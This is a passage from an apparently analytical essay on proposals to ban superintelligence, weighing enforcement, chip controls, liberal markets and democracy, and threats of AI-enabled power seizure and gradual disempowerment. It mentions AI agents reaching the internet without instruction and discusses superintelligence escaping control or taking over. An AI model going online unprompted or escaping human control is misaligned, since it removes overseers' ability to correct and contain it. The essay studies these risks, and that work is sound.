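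We can infer little about millennia from evidence about decades. If each 25-year generation keeps the rule with probability *q*, the rule survives *n* generations with probability *q*ⁿ. At a *q* of 90%, it has a 66% chance of lasting 100 years and about a 1.5% chance of lasting 1,000. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, *q* would have to be about 98%. We cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth from a handful of bans that lasted 50 years, especially as Heninger picked them because they had lasted.

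The comparison with a police state is also weaker than it looks. Bryan Caplan thinks freer neighbours demoralise a totalitarian regime's future leaders. The Soviet Union had such neighbours, but a worldwide regime would have none. Cheap automated surveillance might also let a few believers control everyone else without millions of informers and police officers, and a ban on superintelligence would leave much of that technology legal. Heninger's model is therefore better evidence about twentieth-century police states than about future ones.

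### Why an early ban would be less intrusive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide ban now. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website, they point out that governments already regulate an enormous number of things and ban some dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons. They say one more forbidden research programme might be a big deal to the AI industry but would be "a drop in the bucket" to governments. They note that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and see no reason why this ban would. They would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so while the ban lasts it would avoid the licensed monopoly that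 Dean Ball fears.

This argument depends heavily on timing. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the same website, concludes that governments could probably find and monitor all the relevant facilities with minimal effect on consumer hardware, because training a leading model still takes so many chips and so much electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. In the website's *Chapter 13*, they say that the way to stop everyone without installing spyware on every computer is to act soon.

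*Why a research ban?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, concedes an important part of the case against a ban. It says that if people could ever train powerful AI on widely available hardware, the measures against it would have to become "onerous" and would fail more quickly. Matthew Barnett says much the same. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether governments can keep training expensive without doing too much harm. Yudkowsky and Soares think this requires restricting research, and they would make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. They guess that this would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. If a million people in the world were capable of such work, a thousand would remain undeterred, which is few enough for ordinary detective work. But the police would have to find out who they were, and the other 999,000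 would lose the freedom to publish in their own field.

Article VIII of the draft treaty on the website would restrict work on better chips and on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and Article IX would put auditors inside some organisations that used to do AI research. The ban is therefore hard to describe as covering only a single research programme. The burden would be heavy for chip designers and computer scientists, but still light for nearly everyone else.

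Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes a more cautious case for acting early. He examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, for example because hardware spreads, algorithms improve or someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model. It may be impossible to tell when they have lost it, so he recommends measures that impose relatively little burden now and would let governments restrain AI later. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* similarly argues for stopping AI development soon, because nobody knows at what point it becomes dangerous. Barnett's advice is easier to accept because a government can follow it before deciding whether to ban anything. A legislature that bans AI because it doesn't know where that point is may act well before reaching it, and then has to defend the ban for longer while voters go without whatever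 benefits the technology would have brought.

An early start also helps much less if the restrictions on research fail. A ban that begins in 2027 but does not restrict research on algorithms could leave nearly the same laptops to monitor in 2040 as one that begins in 2035. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think monitoring can last forever. They say humanity will need another way out. One option they discuss is making people smarter, which could help them work out how to build AI that does what they want.

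### Chips as a controlled substance

Alexander's defence of ordinary regulation in Astral Codex Ten is the most detailed, though it concerns a slowdown rather than a permanent ban. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would jointly control how fast AI improves. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Alexander compares this with the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which annoy doctors and patients with extra forms and occasional shortages. Most people hardly notice those rules, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for how annoying regulation makes it to work there. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly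 made AI chipmakers check their customers' identities, and that he saw no warnings about tyranny from Plan A's critics.

Alexander also brings up a much worse precedent, the American ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and powerful cartels. Superintelligence would be banned for everyone, like cocaine, while the chips would be legal but supervised, like Xanax. Enforcement can stay mild as long as people need the supervised chips to build a superintelligence.

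A ban can leave phones and personal computers unregulated for now, because Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's supply to train one leading model. At current growth rates, production of consumer devices would double in the mid-2030s. If it were on course to do so, governments might have to limit and tax the devices or get manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander accepts that Plan A's ban on training new downloadable models is a real loss of freedom. His argument is fairly convincing for the next ten years, but he does not try to show that the same light rules would work for fifty.

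### Keeping the tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to forbid only the most dangerous kind of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he traces the worst risks to a combination of autonomy (acting on its own), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks very well). Full artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. Aguirre would prohibit AGI and superintelligence unless people learn how to build them safely, but keep what he calls Tool AI. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, could stay legal, as could a brilliant adviser on every subject that cannot take any action. The rules would get stricter as a system came closer to combining all three traits.

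For superintelligence, Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any output, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a system. He thinks AGI is harder to define, so he would regulate it first through liability and then through licensing. Companies that built a highly autonomous, general and capable system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful, and their executives might face criminal charges. Companies could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or safe enough. Aguirre calls the computing limits "minimally invasive" because only a few large companies make the chips, and those chips could report their own use or stop working unless someone renewed their permission.

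The limits that define Tool AI may be hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that pushing one of the properties very far tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Companies have also made their systems much more autonomous since he wrote. The OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident got onto the internet without anyone telling them to. A rule against autonomy might therefore face the objection Schlangen made in Reason to the American bill, that it would cover systems people already use.

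The limits on computation would get harder to keep, as Aguirre also says. He cites a study of image-recognition systems in which the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable AI, ten years of progress would cut the requirement by a factor of nearly 10,000. An ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would then take about 10²³, which a hundred good AI chips from 2023 could perform in a month. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would make it apply to more people.

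Aguirre acknowledges that at the national level his scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but he thinks this is much safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI itself. Officials with the power to switch off data centres that train forbidden models could also use it against owners who have offended them. He suggests that each permission could require approval from several parties, which would help if they were really independent.

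### A ban as a defence of self-government

Campaigners for a ban also argue that it would protect the institutions its critics worry about. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that humans control today's most dangerous weapons, but he expects superintelligence to pursue its own objectives and to be able to overpower any country's security forces. If he is right, a government that allows superintelligence gives up its ability to govern. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the same point about sovereignty in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Aguirre describes a slower danger in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay. He thinks AGI could damage public debate and elections so badly that democratic institutions would lose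 their credibility and be replaced.

This argument gives people who care about democracy a reason to want a ban, but it does not show that a ban would work. It also relies on the claim that nobody could control superintelligence. If one government could control it, self-government would still be in danger, because that government would have a weapon that no opposition could match.

Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. He points out that nobody has detonated one in a conflict since 1945, but thousands of bombs have existed in that time, and several countries have acquired their first. On his account, superintelligence becomes dangerous when someone builds it, so the relevant comparison is with the record of preventing states from building nuclear weapons, which is much worse.

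Miotti thinks the resources needed for superintelligence could shrink enough within a few years to make monitoring impossible. In comments on an online forum, he wrote that a ban "isn't a one-and-done" and would protect humanity only while people maintained and updated the institutions behind it, which is close to what Heninger says about persuading each generation. A questioner asked what would happen if the winning coalition included people hostile to technology in general, who then gained power and tried to ban more of it. Miotti agreed that this could happen and said it would be a bad outcome, though better than extinction. A democracy could pass those further bans by ordinary votes, without breaking its own rules.

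## The view that markets and democracy can govern transformative AI

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) that market economies under democratic government are the best means of managing the far future, even one with transformative AI, settlements across space and an economy unrecognisable to anyone alive today. They expect these institutions to need reform, perhaps radical reform. Campaigners for a ban say it would protect self-government from superintelligence. If Goldstein and Salib are right, fear for democracy and markets is a weaker reason for a ban than it seems, and the case for one has to rest mainly on physical danger.

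Goldstein and Salib are arguing against longtermists, who give great moral weight to how the far future turns out. Many longtermists fear that a small early mistake could permanently spoil that future, for instance if one group locked in its values or if people slowly lost their influence as AI took over the work. Goldstein and Salib compare them to Karl Marx, who identified real problems in early industrial capitalism, such as downward pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth, and concluded that a crisis would bring the system down. They point out that wages are now far higher than in Marx's day and political power is more widely spread, because markets and elected governments responded in ways nobody could have predicted in detail.

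One successful transition is a small sample, so most of the paper systematically examines the standard arguments for markets and democracy. Goldstein and Salib work out the conditions under which each argument holds, then ask whether AI, much faster industrial growth or the settlement of space would remove those conditions. For example, the argument that competition keeps prices down requires several competitors, so it would fail if AI left only one. They compare institutions with one another rather than with an ideal future, so a liberal society that achieved a tenth of what was physically possible would satisfy them if no other institutions could do better.

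### Prices and planners

One old argument for markets is that nobody knows enough to run an economy from the centre. The economist Friedrich Hayek observed that much useful knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. A commuter may be unable to say what an extra half hour of sleep is worth to her, but she reveals something about it when she chooses between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. Prices combine millions of such choices, and a manufacturer who sees the price of copper rise will use less without needing to know why.

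Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could help central planners put information together, but they doubt that it could replace the way a market draws that information out. On a stronger version of Hayek's view, the information does not exist until a person faces a price and chooses. One could object that an AI assistant might be able to predict what its user would have chosen, a possibility Goldstein and Salib discussed in a podcast interview, Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*. Such predictions would presumably be more accurate for groceries than for products nobody has tried.

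A second argument concerns efficiency. Economists call an allocation of goods Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is that competitive markets reach such an allocation if nothing interferes with them. The second is that a government can reach any efficient allocation it prefers by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Goldstein and Salib conclude that even a superintelligent planner who cared only about human welfare could not improve on an ideal market. The planner might use fewer resources to get the same result, but trading would also take few resources in a world with such an AI.

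Efficiency is a low standard, however. A commenter on *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill's essay on what society should aim for after superintelligence, noted that a great outcome for one person and misery for eight billion can be Pareto efficient. Goldstein and Salib agree that governments must also tax and redistribute. In the podcast they called inequality a comparatively boring problem with a known solution. That solution works only while voters can still make the richest people pay, so this part of the case for markets depends on the case for democracy.

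### Where markets might fail

The theorems do not hold when markets fail, and Goldstein and Salib examine four kinds of failure.

MacAskill worries that the first country or company to reach resources in space will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners often lose their position. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie once had enormous advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a government can break up a company that becomes too powerful. Goldstein and Salib therefore favor clear private property rights, even for whoever arrives first, over common ownership or equal shares.

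This is only partly reassuring. Trade moves a resource to the people who can use it best, but they pay the original owner, who may stay just as rich. The legal remedy can also be slow. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870, and the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. An AI company whose lead widened every month might be out of a regulator's reach in far less than 41 years.

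Another kind of failure is the externality, a cost or benefit, such as pollution, to people who had no part in a deal. Goldstein and Salib expect most harmful externalities to stay local, as a car crash does, while scientific discoveries can benefit everyone. They also think AI will make harms easier to measure, and so easier to tax. That may be true of smoke and traffic, but the debate about a ban concerns a possible harm to everyone at once, which they treat as a rare exception.

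AI could reduce the costs of finding a partner, checking quality and enforcing an agreement, which economists call transaction costs. The economist Ronald Coase's work suggests why this matters. Suppose a factory earns $100 a day from a process whose smoke costs the laundry next door $150. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory cannot offer enough to buy permission to pollute. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $120 to stop. The smoke stops either way, although the law determines whether the laundry has to pay. If people had perfect information and bargaining cost nothing, they could settle every externality this way.

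The last failure is short-sightedness, since few investors care about returns that will arrive after they die. Goldstein and Salib think people who expected to live for thousands of years would care much more about the distant future. They concede that selfish people with very long lives might still neglect the unborn and favour investments that benefited only themselves. But such people would also gain from faster technological progress, whose benefits are hard for one person to keep to himself.

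They also defend markets as a source of innovation, because firms that invent things make profits and replace firms that do not. This argument would no longer hold if the world ran out of new ideas. Even then, they say, people would have to choose between goods, and markets would help them do it.

### When AI can change what people want

All of this takes people's preferences as given. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) asks what happens to the second welfare theorem when AI can alter those preferences. Perrier analyzes economies where some AI is far better at a task that matters for enforcement than the institutions that are supposed to check it. This condition is written κᵢ > λκ, where κᵢ is the AI's ability at the task, κ is the institutions' ability, and λ is a threshold greater than 1.

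An economist can ask how much money would compensate people for pollution, because pollution does not change their preferences. Manipulation is harder to price because it changes the preferences used to measure the loss. If an AI persuades a man to prefer its company to that of his friends, he is better off by his new preferences but worse off by his old ones. A government cannot set the right tax on this manipulation until it decides which preferences count, and the market cannot settle that question.

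AI systems would also be unusual market participants. Perrier points out that they might modify themselves, merge, or make copies, making it unclear who owned what or how many traders there were. An AI's preferences might vary between settings, so prices that supported a fair outcome in one setting might not do so in another. It is also uncertain whether an AI's welfare should count at all.

Perrier sets out conditions under which redistribution and trade would still work, so the paper does not prove that markets will fail. Advertisers have long changed people's tastes, and market economies have coped. Still, the paper weakens Goldstein and Salib's claim that a planner could not beat the market even in principle, because that claim holds only where the theorems do. But it gives little support to planning, because an AI that could manipulate shoppers could probably also manipulate the officials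 who asked shoppers what they wanted.

### What a leader has to buy

Goldstein and Salib discuss five arguments for democracy and concede that one, the argument from voter knowledge, may become less compelling. It draws on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of recognising the better of two policies, the majority will choose it about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure is above 99.9%. But if AI made a single forecaster right 99% of the time, an election could improve on that accuracy by at most one percentage point. The theorem also requires voters to make mistakes independently, which they would not do if most of them consulted the same AI model.

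They have more faith in selectorate theory, which explains good government by what leaders need to stay in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines two groups. The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. A leader can reward this coalition with private goods, such as contracts, jobs and permission to take bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as schools, courts and clean water.

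A hypothetical country has one million adults and government revenue of $1 billion. If the leader spends it all on public goods, each adult gets a benefit worth $3,000. A dictator who depends on 1,000 army officers could instead give each of them $1 million, so public goods are a poor way to keep their support. A president who needs 500,001 voters could give each of them just under $2,000, so she would do better to spend the money on public goods.

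More generally, if revenue is *R*, the coalition has *W* members and public goods are worth *v* to each person, the leader does better with public goods when *v* > *R*/*W*. In this example, that happens when she has more than about 333,000 supporters. Even under majority rule, a leader can do better by not providing public goods that are worth more than they cost. If public goods were worth $1,500 to each adult, they would be worth one and a half times their cost, but the president would still please her supporters more by dividing the money among them. In practice, leaders spend some money on public goods and some on rewarding their supporters.

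A larger selectorate makes the dictator's supporters more loyal. If he could recruit replacements from the whole adult population, an officer who helped to overthrow him would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of a place in the next coalition. The officer would therefore stay loyal for much less than $1 million, and the dictator could keep the difference. In a democracy, a voter who switches sides risks little, because they have about an even chance of being in the next winning coalition.

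Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found evidence that fits this account. They compared 176 of the most democratic leaders since 1952 with 179 of the most autocratic. Income per person grew by 3.04% a year under the average democrat and 1.78% under the average autocrat. Among leaders with small coalitions, those whose countries had flourishing black markets had a 10% chance of lasting 19 years in office, while those who delivered peace and fast growth had a 10% chance of lasting 13.5 years. The researchers call their measures of coalition size "crude and primitive", and democracies differ from dictatorships in many other ways that could affect growth.

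Their most striking case is Leopold II, who governed well only where he needed broad support. As king of Belgium, he depended on an elected government, and he backed public works, wider voting rights and laws to protect women and children. He was also the personal owner of the Congo from 1885 to 1908. There he depended on a small armed force and ruled through slave labour, and as many as 10 million people may have died.

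Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change a leader's incentives. The electorate might be larger and the budget much bigger, but the leader would still need votes. In the example above, multiplying both the revenue and the value of public goods by ten does not change the president's choice. If revenue grew faster than the value of public goods, she would have more reason to favour her own half of the country.

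A greater danger is that AI could shrink the coalition. Every ruler so far has needed people to collect taxes, keep records and carry weapons. In the Forethought interview, Goldstein and Salib discussed how loyal AI officials and soldiers could free an autocrat from that need. In their example, a dictator who needed only ten people could offer each of them $100 million. Selectorate theory explains why a leader who needs votes tends to govern well, but not why a leader with an obedient army would keep holding elections. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, a later paper by two of the theory's originators, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, adds that a leader who fears revolution may either expand public goods or suppress those that help people organise, such as freedom of assembly. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its money, which AI could also change.

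### Promises, mistakes and compromise

Another argument for democracy is that it can make promises believable. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a country where the rich hold power and the poor might revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the rich would rather share some of their wealth than risk losing everything. But the poor know that the rich may take the money back once the danger passes, so they have little reason to accept. If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor can keep taxes high after the crisis, which makes the promise to share believable.

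This works only if the rich have something to fear. Goldstein and Salib admit that AI might help a state detect a revolt before it starts, and they are unsure whether revolution will become less likely. They note that if Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is correct, cheap and powerful weapons could give leaders more reason to fear citizens. That would strengthen the citizens' bargaining position, but it would also give leaders a strong reason to watch everyone, which is the rationale for Bostrom's freedom tags.

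Democracy is also good at correcting mistakes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this to become more valuable as the future gets harder to predict and as longer lifespans let dictators rule longer. It is probably their best argument, because it does not require voters to understand AI. But an election can correct only mistakes that a society survives and can undo. A legislature can repeal a bad tax on AI within a year, but it cannot recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It could do nothing about a superintelligence that had escaped control.

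Their final argument is that democracy lets people with different values live together. Legislatures produce compromises, and rights protect those who lose a vote. Compromise would be more important in a future with enhanced humans and many kinds of AI, where there may be more to disagree about and more destructive ways to fight. It might also be harder to reach, since the losers of an election accept the result largely because they expect another chance. A group that expected AI to give the winners a permanent advantage would have much less reason to accept defeat.

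### The long reflection

Goldstein and Salib say little directly about bans on AI. They come to the subject through the long reflection, a proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what it values before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, he writes that people would then be able to "reflect upon what we truly desire". Robin Hanson's *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) collects suggestions for how long it should last, which range from centuries to a million years.

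Goldstein and Salib suspect that a long reflection would require more than bans on AI development and space settlement. Ordinary economic growth also transforms a society, and at 3% a year it would make output about 369 times larger after 200 years. People who wanted 200 years to prepare for change on that scale would therefore have to prevent even modest growth. Slower growth would only postpone the problem. At 0.1% a year, output would still grow about 22,000-fold over the 10,000 years that some supporters of a long reflection have in mind.

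Supporters could answer that growth does not require irreversible change. People could become 360 times richer through better medicine, housing and entertainment without settling other stars or giving any AI permanent power. Hanson doubts that anyone could separate the two for long. He argues that small choices by many people add up, within decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He thinks preventing such changes for centuries would require global coordination strong enough to count as world government.

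Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity would have to become safe before the reflection could begin, and that ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power. Creating either would be the kind of momentous decision that people were supposed to reflect on first.

These are good objections to holding society still for centuries, but they apply much less to a ban on superintelligence, which would leave most ordinary growth alone. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end with scientific consensus and public support, and neither requires the rest of the economy to stop. Someone could accept everything Goldstein and Salib say about growth and still sign the Statement. The growth argument counts mainly against a ban meant to keep society as it is until people agree on their values.

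MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one version of what he calls viatopia, a society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. In *Viatopia* he asks whether people should speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and he leaves the question open. Goldstein and Salib object to his formal definition, which requires an expected value of at least 50% of the best feasible outcome. They imagine a well-meaning group that seizes power and has a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50%, which yields 10% on average. A liberal society certain to reach 45% would be far better, but only the coup has any chance of meeting the definition. The example is a stronger objection to the definition than to MacAskill's politics, since he also wants to keep many futures open and avoid war.

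A third possibility is that an artificial superintelligence could do the reflecting, completing millions of years' worth of thought in an hour. Goldstein and Salib would let it publish its conclusions and argue for them like anyone else, but not impose them.

### Votes that anyone could copy

Under the slogan "liberalism forever", the authors would still change today's laws. They think markets could absorb AI fairly easily. If an AI faithfully serves its owner, courts can punish the owner when the AI does harm. If an AI has goals of its own, the authors would give it legal rights and duties, so that it could gain from honest dealing and lose by breaking the law. Officials would need ways to tell one AI from another, settle disputes and protect AIs from abuse.

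*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar case for letting digital people own property, sign contracts and sue humans who injure them. It also warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving AIs more legitimate power. An AI that can own property can legally save, invest and eventually hire people. Before it knew how far it could trust AIs, a government would therefore have to decide how much wealth they could accumulate.

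Voting is harder to extend to AIs because they are cheap to copy. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters, and running an AI that qualifies for a vote costs $20. For $2 billion, one person could create 100 million AI voters designed to agree with him. Leaders would then have to please whoever owned the most computers, and the incentives that selectorate theory describes would disappear.

Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. An AI that only carries out its owner's wishes would get no vote, because the owner already has one. AIs with their own values could share a fixed fraction of the total vote, or the law could limit how many copies of an AI anyone makes. The law could also require new AIs to vary randomly in their political views or to hold basic liberal values. Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution so that a temporary majority could not remove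 them.

A cap would help less than it might seem. If AIs held 20% of the votes and all voted the same way, their candidate could win with just over 37.5% of the human vote. Random variation among the AIs would make such a bloc less likely, but officials would have to check that developers had introduced it. Requiring every new voter to hold liberal values would let the government decide what part of the electorate believed, which is a strange power for a liberal state to have. To enforce a limit on copies, the government would have to know who was running which models, and that would take some of the same supervision of computers that critics dislike in a ban.

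Excluding AIs altogether would be simpler, but it might be unjust. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, whose mind is much like an adult human's. She has to obey society's rules but cannot vote, own property or enter into contracts of her own accord. Her maker prevents her from forming political opinions because they might annoy customers. It would be hard to justify treating an AI like Emma this way. Goldstein and Salib say that the right voting rules depend partly on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally, but they leave that question open.

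One could also use AI in voting without creating new voters. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that reads each bill and votes according to its owner's preferences. This would bring back direct democracy without requiring everyone to study legislation. Citizens would formally keep equal voting power, but a company that supplied most of the delegates could change the result of a vote by slightly adjusting how they interpreted their owners' wishes.

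### Whether a liberal state could still forbid superintelligence

The argument assumes that a society comes through the arrival of transformative AI with its people alive and its institutions working. Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions would serve such a society best, and illustrate their view with a civilisation that has spread across much of the reachable universe. They do not argue that the first superintelligence would be safe, so someone who expects it to kill everyone could still agree with them about which institutions would be best after a safer transition.

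The economics behind this view also allows for a ban. The usual remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the expected harm. If training a superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives. Even at $1 million a life, far less than American regulators assume, the tax would be $80 trillion. No company could pay it, so the tax would amount to a ban. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be eight lives and the tax $8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Two people with the same liberal principles could therefore disagree completely about a ban because they disagreed about the risk.

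Other liberal remedies fail in a similar way. Courts cannot make a company compensate the dead. Coasean bargaining would require a laboratory to get consent from everyone it put at risk, including children and people not yet born. Perrier calls some rights non-fungible, meaning that no amount of goods would leave the holder equally satisfied without them. If people have a right of that kind not to be put at risk of extinction, the government has to protect it directly rather than put a price on it.

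*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, reaches a similar view from the opposite starting point. Its author still thinks markets made ordinary people in rich countries better off than medieval kings, but he thinks they are probably leading the world towards an uncontrollable superintelligence, because the danger arises where markets are weakest.

Goldstein and Salib's arguments are more useful for deciding what kind of ban a liberal state could accept. If error correction is one of democracy's main strengths, voters should be able to repeal the ban if they find it was a mistake. An ordinary statute meets that test, even one labeled permanent, as the Sanders–Casar ban would be. A treaty that no member could leave, or an agency with the power to prolong its own mandate, would not. But the easier it is for voters to end a ban, the less other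 countries can rely on it, which is a problem for its supporters.

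## The view that transformative AI would undo markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions would serve people best after transformative AI arrives. Other writers doubt that markets and elections would survive its arrival. Some expect whoever controls the first superintelligence to seize power. Some expect governments and companies to gradually stop serving a public they no longer need, and others fear that one set of rulers could make its values permanent. All of this could happen even if AI does exactly what its owners want. Obedient AI might even make things worse, since it would never refuse a tyrant's orders.

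### Whoever controls a superintelligence

The 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) starts from the premise that liberal democracy needs a balance of power in which no single person can do too much damage. It describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to take over. The superintelligence could defeat any soldiers the president sent to capture the data centres, and the agency could refuse an order from Congress to hand the system over. Democracy would then exist only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI". The author expects a global dictatorship by default, whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system.

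The argument's military premise comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat humanity. A superintelligence that could do this for its own purposes could presumably also do it for its owner. Anyone who wants a ban because they accept the premise should therefore also worry about a superintelligence that obeys its owner.

The author allows two exceptions. One is slow progress, provided that many people control AI at every stage and that no new generation can overpower all the existing copies of the last one. Suppose someone secretly owns 20 new systems and other people own 1,000 older ones. The secret owner loses if each new system is as powerful as 10 old ones, but wins if each is as powerful as 100. The author doubts that these conditions will hold, because the best models need supercomputers, companies have strong reasons not to share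 them, and sharing them makes misuse easier. Scott Alexander estimates that downloadable models are only months behind, which is mildly reassuring, but even that lag could be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly.

The other exception is a superintelligence that would itself protect democracy and refuse orders that violate civil liberties. The law could require developers to train it that way and let auditors watch, before anyone at the company became powerful enough to turn them away. But the system would have to resist later attempts to change its values, even by people who had found a mistake in them. It might also prevent a better form of government from replacing liberal democracy. One reader suggested building an AI that accepts correction and ordering it to design one that doesn't. Another replied that people would then have to be able to trust the first AI, which is much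 the same problem.

Another reader pointed out that America stayed a democracy when it had a uniquely powerful weapon, the atomic bomb, and that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed it, did not take over. This is good evidence of how scientists in public service tend to behave, but weaker evidence of what they could have done. Oppenheimer had no aircrews or uranium plants of his own, and a bomb cannot collect taxes or patrol a street. A superintelligence might do all of these things. The same reader gave a more recent example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which the company used its AI's hacking ability to help fix other people's software when it could have kept the flaws secret. That is encouraging, although keeping the flaws secret was much less tempting than controlling the world would be.

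The reader also expected officials to step in before any laboratory became too powerful. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* gives this some support, concluding that current laws seem adequate for a government to take control of human-level AI as a military technology. But then the president, or whoever runs the seized project, would have the superintelligence. *By Strong Default* considers a government takeover of a private company's system more likely than the DARPA story. Even a well-behaved American government would leave more than 95% of the world's people without a say, as the reader who trusted it admitted.

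People inside an organisation can also refuse to take part in a coup. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. An engineer at an AI company could likewise leak a plot or refuse to run the system. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this freedom to refuse as one of the ties between governments and ordinary people, and warn that automated forces could remove it. A laboratory that had automated most of its research would also employ fewer people who might object. Defection is therefore a safeguard, but it works best early on, when a plot still needs many accomplices.

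Another objection is that several superintelligences might exist and police one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which competitors soon catch up with the first builder and governments adapt without much trouble. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect several rival powers because they think robotics and a shortage of suitable training data will slow the leader down. This is probably the best reply to the prediction of a single global dictator, but it gives much less reason to think that voters would keep their power. Medieval barons kept one another in check for centuries without giving peasants a vote, and companies and states with rival AIs could do the same if they didn't need the public.

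### When nobody needs the public

Kulveit and colleagues call this slower danger gradual disempowerment. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People have money to spend mainly because somebody wants their work.

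Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. According to an account the paper takes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, this need helped make states more responsive. A ruler who wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. If AI did the work, generated the taxable profits and staffed the police, rulers would have much less reason to do either.

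This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose customers to one that does not, and a government may fear falling behind a rival. Employers also must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules and minimum-wage laws for human workers, but have few such obligations for AI. People who expect machines to take over an occupation stop training for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

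Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome and a severe one. In the mild one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In the severe one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is booming. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats even the mild outcome as an enormous loss and says the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

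Drago and Laine make a similar argument with a different comparison. Many countries with a lot of oil or minerals have poor, badly governed populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to educate anyone beyond the people who run the wells. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" when the money comes from AI instead. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a state that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools. They also think this curse would be stronger than oil's, because oil runs out and still takes people to extract, guard and tax.

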